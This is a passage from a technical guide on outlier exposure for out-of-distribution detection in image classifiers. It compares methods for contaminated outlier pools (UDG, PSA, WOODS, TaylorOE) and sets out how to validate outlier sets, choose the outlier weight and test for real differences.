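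They also prove that such filtering can work in a simple mathematical model. The normal data is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. The pool is the mixture

$$U_{\text{mix}}=\nu\,U_X+(1-2\nu)\,Q_q+\nu\,P_X ,$$

where U_X is a distribution of informative outliers on a sphere just outside the normal data, Q_q supplies easy outliers far away, and P_X is the normal data itself. Most of the pool is easy outliers, which any reasonable detector rejects, while the contamination penalises good detectors for accepting it. The method has three steps:

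1. Estimate the centre of the normal data by averaging the labelled examples.
2. Keep only the pool examples whose distance from this estimate falls between two limits. The lower limit removes contamination and the upper limit removes easy outliers.
3. Move the centre of the ball slightly so that as few of the remaining examples as possible lie within a set distance of it, even after an attacker has shifted them.

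The method needs a number of normal examples proportional to d/γ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures the margin between normal data and outliers. Without a pool, the number is proportional to d/γ². With d = 10,000 and γ about 3.2, the pool reduces the number of normal examples needed tenfold. The number of pool examples the theorem requires grows as 1/ν², so a pool with half the share of informative outliers has to be four times as large.

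The filter works in this model because, in high dimensions, almost all points of a Gaussian cloud lie at nearly the same distance from its centre, so contamination and informative outliers form separate shells. Photographs of dogs and wolves don't separate as clearly. The model also gives contamination and informative outliers the same share, ν, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where contamination alone increases.

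### Sorting the pool by clusters

Instead of discarding the contamination, a method can try to recover its labels. Yang and colleagues do this with unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), which they propose along with a benchmark, SCOOD, that sorts test images by content instead of by source. UDG repeats these steps on every pass over the data:

1. It computes features for all labelled and unlabelled images with the current network and groups them into 1,000 clusters, or 2,000 for CIFAR-100.
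2. For each cluster, it computes the share of images that carry the label of a single class.
3. If that share is over 80%, it gives the cluster's unlabelled images the same label and adds them to the labelled data for that pass.
4. It trains the network to be unconfident on the unlabelled images in all other clusters.

As an extra task, the network learns to predict each image's cluster. If 130 of a cluster's 150 images are labelled dogs, for example, the method labels the other 20 as dogs too, but if only 100 are, the other 50 stay in the outlier set. The sorting starts again on each pass, so later passes can correct early mistakes.

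On CIFAR-10, the sorting alone lowered the mean FPR95 of OE from 50.5% to 40.9%, and adding the extra task lowered it to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, still two points below that of an ordinary classifier. UDG also did better than removing images one by one according to the network's confidence. The worst alternative moved a fixed share of the pool into the labelled data from the start of training, when the network could hardly tell the classes apart.

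On CIFAR-100, UDG was much less successful. It lowered the mean FPR95 from 80.1% to 75.5%, but reduced accuracy by a further two points, to 68.5%. When the test outliers were CIFAR-10 images, the FPR95 rose from 79.7% to 83.4%.

The 80% rule probably makes UDG unsuitable for heavily contaminated pools. If the pool contains as many dogs as the labelled data does, a cluster containing only dogs will have labels on only about half its images. That is below the 80% threshold, so UDG will treat all the unlabelled dogs in the cluster as outliers.

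### Setting doubtful images aside

UDG classifies every unlabelled image as either normal or an outlier. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (PSA) adds the option of leaving an image out of training. PSA first trains on the labelled data for 30 passes and records the range of their energy scores, with the sign reversed so that higher means more normal. On CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image that scores higher than 90% of the labelled images joins the labelled data under its predicted class. One that scores lower than 70% of them becomes an outlier, and the network doesn't train on the images in between. After 200 passes, PSA keeps the sorting fixed and trains the network again on the result.

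PSA reduces contamination in the outlier set but doesn't eliminate it, because its outlier limit is fairly loose. If unlabelled dogs scored just like labelled ones, PSA would still count 30% of them as outliers when it sets its limits, drop 60% and label 10%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OE | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ET-OOD, which forms its clusters with energy scores | 22.8% | 76.9% |
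| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

PSA kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 94.5%, about the same as an ordinary classifier. Some of its lead comes from training longer than UDG did and from an additional loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes the selected outliers away from them. Without the middle group, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 20.5%, so leaving out doubtful images accounts for about seven points.

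The choice of limits mattered more than any of these parts:

| Unlabelled images count as outliers if they score below | FPR95, label given above the 90% mark | FPR95, label given above the 60% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every labelled image | 49.1% | 66.6% |
| All but the lowest 1% | 34.9% | 68.0% |
| All but the lowest 10% | 13.7% | 85.3% |
| All but the lowest 30% | 13.1% | 21.2% |
| All but the lowest 50% | 14.2% | 17.4% |

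A very strict outlier limit gave a nearly clean set, but the resulting network did worse than an ordinary classifier, whose FPR95 was 46.0%. A loose limit raised FPR95 by about a point. In this pool, at least, losing near outliers did far more damage than keeping some images of the training classes. The right-hand column shows the danger of labelling too many images with PSA. This will train the network to classify wolves as dogs with full confidence, which is worse than not using the wolf images.

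### Constraining the detector

The method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, called WOODS, leaves the pool unsorted. It trains a detector to accept as few pool images as possible while still accepting about 95% of the labelled images. If a is the share of normal images that the detector accepts, and the contamination looks like the labelled data, then

$$\text{share of the pool accepted}=(1-\pi)\,a+\pi\cdot\text{FPR},$$

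where FPR is the share of true outliers accepted. With π = 0.1 and a fixed at 0.95, the contamination contributes 0.855 whatever the detector does with the outliers. The total can only fall from 0.955 to 0.855 if the detector rejects more of the true outliers. The network doesn't have to know which images those are.

In practice, training works as follows:

1. WOODS starts from a trained classifier and treats an image as normal if its energy is below zero. A smooth curve replaces the sharp cut-off so that training can use gradients.
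2. For each batch, the loss is the share of pool images accepted, plus one penalty if the detector rejects too many labelled images and another if the classification loss exceeds twice its starting value.
3. After each pass, WOODS increases the weight of a penalty if the network is still breaking that limit by more than a small tolerance.

For a simplified two-class version, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the detector approaches the one that clean outliers would have produced. The error from limited data is proportional to 1/π, so it is twenty times as large when the clean fraction π is 0.05 as when the whole pool is clean. They acknowledge that the measure of flexibility in their bound may not shrink for deep networks, and argue that fine-tuning with a small learning rate limits this problem.

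The reasoning holds only if the contaminating images resemble the labelled data as a whole. If they are all dogs, a CIFAR-10 detector can reject half of all dogs and still accept 95% of normal images. Rejecting dogs lowers the share of the pool that the detector accepts, so this mistake improves the objective. A separate limit for each class would prevent this but add more settings to manage.

WOODS was also designed to use the images that a deployed system has already received as its auxiliary set. Such a pool is usually very contaminated, but its outliers are the kind the system encounters in use. Katz-Samuels and colleagues imitated this case by taking the outliers in the pool from the same dataset as the test outliers. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and a clean fraction of only 0.1, the mean FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS and 18.9% for plain OE, compared with 45.0% for plain OE with a completely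 clean pool of 300K Random Images. Outliers that match those in use can therefore help much more than a clean pool, although the networks trained with matching outliers also trained for twice as long.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS outside CIFAR, with plant photographs for disease classification as the normal data. The pool combines held-out plant photographs with general photographs from ImageNet-O. This mixture is still made by hand from two very different sources, so it is easier to separate than the images a plant-disease app would receive.

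### Limiting the loss on confident images

Fukuda and Aizawa change only the outlier loss. The logarithm in that loss has the series

$$-\log p=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n},$$

and their method, TaylorOE, stops after t terms. The paper prints n! in place of n, which is probably a slip. With n!, the full series would add up to e^(1−p) − 1, and everything after the first dozen or so terms would be negligible. Fukuda and Aizawa nevertheless find differences between t = 250 and t = 300.

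The full logarithm grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the shortened series levels off. This weakens the push on images for which the network gives most classes almost no probability. The force on the logit of class k becomes

$$\frac1K\Big(p_k\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j-w_k\Big),\qquad w_j=1-(1-p_j)^t .$$

With t = 20 and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine classes, the force on a dog image classified with 0.99 confidence falls from 0.89 to 0.02. For a true outlier at 0.30 confidence, it falls only from 0.20 to 0.15. The loss now has little effect on the contaminating images but still acts on the true outliers.

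The best t depends on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the uniform target gives each class a probability of 0.01. At that probability, w is only 0.18 for t = 20 but 0.95 for t = 300. In the experiments, the best values for CIFAR-10 were t = 20 with a clean fraction of 0.1 and t = 30 with a clean fraction of 0.5. For CIFAR-100, the best value was t = 300, the highest tried.

Fukuda and Aizawa compared the three training methods on the same contaminated pools:

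| Clean fraction | CIFAR-10: OE | CIFAR-10: WOODS | CIFAR-10: TaylorOE | CIFAR-100: OE | CIFAR-100: WOODS | CIFAR-100: TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 57.8% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 11.9% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 59.9% | 50.9% |
| 0.05 | 28.1% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 61.3% |

TaylorOE did best on the contaminated pools, and with both methods even a pool that was 95% contaminated was better than none. On CIFAR-100, TaylorOE also beat plain OE by almost nine points with the clean pool, so the images that the researchers mixed in don't explain all of its advantage there. The filtered pool may still contain some CIFAR-100 classes, or the gentler loss may suit a classifier with many classes. In its original experiments, WOODS had no advantage over plain OE on CIFAR-100 with a clean pool (46.6%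 against 45.0%).

When dogs are a training class, TaylorOE can't distinguish a dog in the auxiliary set from a wolf that the network mistakes for a dog. It reduces the effect of both on training, so it loses some of the benefit of near outliers. Fukuda and Aizawa noticed this when they combined TaylorOE with DivOE, which alters outliers to make them harder. On a half-contaminated pool for CIFAR-100, the combination had an FPR95 of 47.6%, compared with 45.5% for TaylorOE alone.

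If a pool is only lightly contaminated, the measured gains on CIFAR-10 are too small to justify a special method, and removing duplicates and matching class names is probably enough. TaylorOE is the easiest of the methods to add to existing code, while WOODS makes more sense for images collected from a running system. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the settings for WOODS using clean outliers held back from the pool, and Fukuda and Aizawa chose t for TaylorOE by the FPR95 on a validation set, so a user with only an unsorted pool would have to label a sample of it first.

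## How to test whether a chosen outlier set works

Published results carry over only roughly to a new outlier set, because they depend on the normal data, the network and the test outliers. Anyone who assembles a set therefore has to test it on their own task. The baseline for this test is the same classifier trained for the same number of steps without auxiliary outliers. If the baseline trains for less time, a gain from longer training can look like a gain from the outliers.

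### Keeping the outlier groups apart

Besides the auxiliary outliers, the user needs validation outliers for choosing settings such as λ, and test outliers for the final score. No class should appear in more than one of these three groups. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) enforces this rule. It reports that some auxiliary classes in the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark were also test classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

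Their CIFAR benchmark is worth copying. They started from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 that relate to CIFAR, which left 597 auxiliary classes. They set aside 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for validation and use the other classes only for testing. They offer no auxiliary set for ImageNet-1K, partly because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test outliers.

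Auxiliary and test outliers can come from the same source even when their classes differ. The 597 auxiliary classes and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, so a network could detect Tiny ImageNet images as outliers by recognising their source alone. At least one test set should come from a different source than the auxiliary set. Another should come from the same source as the normal data, as CIFAR-10 does when CIFAR-100 is the normal data.

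A user who starts from a pre-trained network should also state which test classes were in the pre-training data. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers on test outliers taken from ImageNet-21K. The models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting these outliers, although their classification accuracy hardly differed from that of other strong models.

The test outliers should stay unused until every setting is final. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which examines a benchmark for answering questions about pictures, calls choosing a model on the test set "a subtle form of overfitting".

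### Choosing the outlier weight

A user without spare outliers can make validation outliers from the training images. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for a variant of OE called OECC, which has two weights to choose. It minimises

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda_1\,(A-\bar c)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\tfrac1K-f_k(x')\Big| ,$$

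where A is the accuracy on the training data, c̄ is the average confidence on normal images, and x′ runs over the auxiliary outliers. For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, they chose both weights between 0.03 and 0.09 with seven synthetic validation sets:

- uniform random pixels;
- the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images;
- the geometric mean of two training images;
- training images cut into 16 patches and shuffled;
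- training images with speckle noise;
- training images with shifted and reordered colour channels;
- training images with inverted colour channels.

These sets are free and don't overlap with the test outliers, but tuning on them may favour weights that suit artificial images. With outliers as the positive class, OECC lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 38.5% with plain OE to 28.9%. Half of the reduction came from three synthetic test sets, and another third from images of house numbers. On textures, scenes and CIFAR-10 images, the FPR95 fell by only three points on average. The new loss might have produced this pattern with any validation set, so the pattern is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a bias.

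Speckle noise and odd colours also leave the object recognisable, so a weight that does well on these sets may make the classifier reject noisy pictures of its own classes. Shuffled patches are safer, though a small object can fit inside one patch. For text, Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided the problem by using other real datasets as validation outliers, such as film reviews and general questions when the normal data were newsgroup posts.

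In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that score an already trained network and found that the choice of validation outliers could change which detector came first. They then compared three substitutes for real validation outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, a detector with three adjustable parameters reached an AUROC of 71.8% when tuned on Gaussian noise, 85.7% on adversarially altered training images and 86.2% on left-out training classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with one parameter scored about 89.6% with all three substitutes. Plain OE may be less sensitive to the choice because it has only one weight, but they did not test it.

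Testing on left-out classes is easy to adapt to OE. The user removes one or two normal classes, which the auxiliary set must not contain, then trains on the rest with several values of λ and scores each network on the removed classes. After repeating this with other classes, the user picks the λ with the best average and trains the final network on all the classes. This procedure takes a lot of compute, since five values of λ and five choices of classes require 25 training runs. It also tests only near outliers, so the user should add a validation set of far ones.

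Someone with several real outlier collections can use each in turn for validation and the others for testing. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) does this in two of its three medical settings, with ten trials on newly drawn images. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on the validation set.

### Changing one property at a time

To find out how many outliers are enough, the user can follow the design of Liznerski and colleagues and double the number at each step:

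1. Shuffle the pool and take the first image, then the first two, the first four, and so on. Each set then contains the smaller ones, so each step only adds images.
2. Keep the number of outliers per batch and the number of training steps constant. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* does this by repeating the outliers until they match the length of the normal data.
3. Repeat the whole sweep with several shuffles.

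New shuffles are more informative than new random seeds for the same shuffle. Suppose the choice of images and the training seed each cause a standard deviation of one point. The average of five shuffles with one run each then has a standard error of √(2/5), or 0.63 points. The average of five runs on a single shuffle has a standard error of √(1 + 1/5), or 1.10 points, because all five runs use the same images and averaging them doesn't reduce the error from that choice.

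Other comparisons need similar care:

| Property | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Images per class | Classes and source |
| Variety | Number of classes | Total images and source |
| Kind | Photographs, generated images or noise | Total images, image size and compression, and subjects where possible |
| Distance | Similarity of the outlier classes to the normal classes | Total images, number of classes and source |

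Outlier sets often can't be matched perfectly. Mukhoti and colleagues' nearest outliers, for instance, were also the most varied. The user can report the difference in variety, or add a set that is varied but far from the in-distribution data.

The best λ may also differ between sets, so fixing it in advance can favour one of them by accident. It is fairer to try the same short list of λ values with every set and use the validation outliers to choose the best value for each.

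### Separate scores for near and far outliers

An average over all the test outliers can hide opposite changes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report these results for OE, averaged over three training runs, with the MSP of an ordinary classifier as the baseline:

| Normal data | Near AUROC, baseline | Near AUROC, OE | Far AUROC, baseline | Far AUROC, OE | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
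| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, OE improved near detection but worsened far detection. The mean of the two scores rose by only 0.2 points, which on its own would look like no effect.

Even the near score can be misleading, because on CIFAR-100 it averages results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet shares its source with the auxiliary set. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no gain on CIFAR-10 images, so much of the eight-point improvement may come from Tiny ImageNet. A separate score for each test set would show whether it does. Lunardi and colleagues' rule of training with outliers at one distance and testing on outliers at the other also helps to rule out gains that arise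 only because the test outliers resemble the auxiliary ones.

Classification accuracy should be reported with these scores, because training with outliers can lower it. *BootOOD* gives as one reason that the classifier has to accommodate a wide variety of outliers. In the OECC experiments on CIFAR-100, the outlier term alone cut the FPR95 from 62.7% to 26.8% but lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 71.3%. Adding the confidence term raised accuracy to 73.1% and the FPR95 to 28.9%. The user should also check the accuracy and acceptance rate of each class, to catch contamination that affects only one class.

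### Known classes from a new camera

A detector can pass all these tests and still fail on images of its own classes from a new camera or in a new style. Li and colleagues (2025) found the accuracy loss of over 10% in such a test, on networks that OE had made better at detecting most new classes. They trained with the 597 auxiliary classes at λ = 0.5 and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested on images of the known classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression.

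The auxiliary set consists of ImageNet photographs, as do STL-10 and much of CINIC-10. The networks may have learned to treat pictures that look like ImageNet as outliers. That could explain part of the loss, but it can't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR images.

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) had already found the same conflict and proposed Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) as a remedy. They added Gaussian noise to the normal test images and measured accuracy. The FPR95 treats normal images as the positive class.

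| Normal data | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No auxiliary outliers | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE, shrunken ImageNet-1K | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE, 597 classes | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL, 597 classes | 96.1% | 87.9% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No auxiliary outliers | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
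| CIFAR-100 | OE, 597 classes | 80.2% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL, 597 classes | 80.9% | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | No auxiliary outliers | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | OE, other 800 classes | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL, other 800 classes | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, OE hardly changed accuracy on clean images but lowered it by 7 to 15 points on noisy ones, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the drop. ImageNet-1K includes many dogs, cats and vehicles, which overlap with CIFAR-10's classes, and this may be why it did more harm than the 597 filtered classes. On ImageNet-200, OE hardly lowered accuracy on noisy images, but it also improved detection much less.

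Zhang, Feng and colleagues also varied the weight of plain OE on CIFAR-10:

| λ | Classification error, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

The smallest weight gave nine-tenths of the improvement in detection with less than half the loss of accuracy. A search for λ should therefore include values far below the usual 0.5. Although Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe the settings as the same, the error rates don't match those in the previous table, so only the trend is reliable.

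Their explanation is a lower bound on the classification loss for shifted images of known classes:

$$\text{loss on shifted images}\;\ge\; C-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x')-\log K\big]^{1/2}-2d .$$

L(x′) is the OE loss on a test outlier, and log K is its minimum. As detection training succeeds, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the bound rises. d measures how differently the available networks can behave on shifted images and on outliers. If d is large, the bound is uninformative. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is limited because some outliers resemble shifted images, but a flexible network may still be able to treat the two groups very differently. The constant C has no stated value, so the theorem gives a reason for the conflict but not an estimate of its size.

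DUL avoids the conflict by using a different outlier score. The network outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With three classes, the outputs (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give the first class an average probability of 80%, but that probability is less certain in the second case, where its standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0.04. DUL fine-tunes the network to increase this spread on auxiliary outliers and penalizes changes to the average probabilities. It then uses the spread as the outlier score, while the average probabilities still give the label.

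The new score is essential. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues added the penalty but not the new score to plain OE, with shrunken ImageNet-1K as the outliers, accuracy on noisy images recovered to 87.4% but the FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%.

These experiments measure whether the classifier labels shifted images correctly, but the detector may still reject those images. To test both, a user can set the threshold on ordinary validation images and then apply it to labelled pictures from the new camera. If the detector accepts 70% of the pictures and the classifier labels 90% of those correctly, the system gives a right answer on 63% of all the pictures. The user can compare this figure with the baseline's.

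Before testing, the user has to decide which changes to an image the detector should accept. They might accept a slight blur, for example, but reject a finger over the lens. The full-spectrum tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* count all images of known classes as normal, even if they are corrupted or in a different style. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some artefacts make a prediction so unreliable that the detector should reject the image.

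### Telling a real difference from noise

Two outlier sets often differ by a few tenths of a point, which can easily be chance. Suppose a detector accepts 500 of 10,000 test outliers, for an FPR95 of 5% with normal images as the positive class. The standard error from sampling the test outliers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0022 ,$$

or 0.22 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. With only 1,000 test outliers, the standard error is 0.69 points. The threshold adds further error, because it comes from a limited sample of normal images.

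Training runs can vary more than that. For DUL on CIFAR-10 with the 597 classes, Zhang, Feng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.67 points in FPR95. With that spread, if a user trains three networks on each of two outlier sets, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.67 × √(2/3), or 0.55 points. A true difference of 0.3 points would be too small to detect reliably. The user would need about 40 runs per set for that difference to equal two standard errors.

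Trying many sets makes the problem worse. If ten sets are equally good and each gets one training run with the same spread, the best will look about a point better than average by luck. The user should therefore pick the best set on validation outliers, retrain the model on that set with new seeds, and only then score it on the test outliers.

### What to test next when a result looks wrong

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
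|---|---|---|
| Good far detection, poor near detection | The auxiliary outliers don't require fine features | Replace some with nearer outliers, or try MixOE, with the total unchanged |
| Better near detection, worse far detection | The set covers too few kinds of outlier | Replace some with broad photographs and score each far set separately |
| Lower accuracy on all classes | λ is too high, or contamination is widespread | Cut λ tenfold, then inspect a random sample of the set |
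| One known class often rejected | The set contains that class | Inspect the auxiliary images that the baseline assigns to the class, remove the true members and retrain |
| Normal accuracy on clean images, poor accuracy on a new camera | OE has made the network unsure about shifted images | Try much smaller values of λ, then DUL |
| Very different scores on test sets with similar content | The network uses resizing or compression as a cue | Process all the images in the same way and retrain |
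| Large variation between draws | The set is too small, or a few images dominate it | Repeat one draw with several seeds, then double the set |
| Large variation between seeds with the same draw | Training is unstable | Add runs and lengthen training before comparing sets |
| Good validation score, poor test score | The validation outliers are too easy or too similar to the auxiliary ones | Validate on left-out classes or another collection |
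| No gain from a larger set | The new images add little variety, or training is too short to use them | Check how often training reaches each image, then add new classes with the total unchanged |
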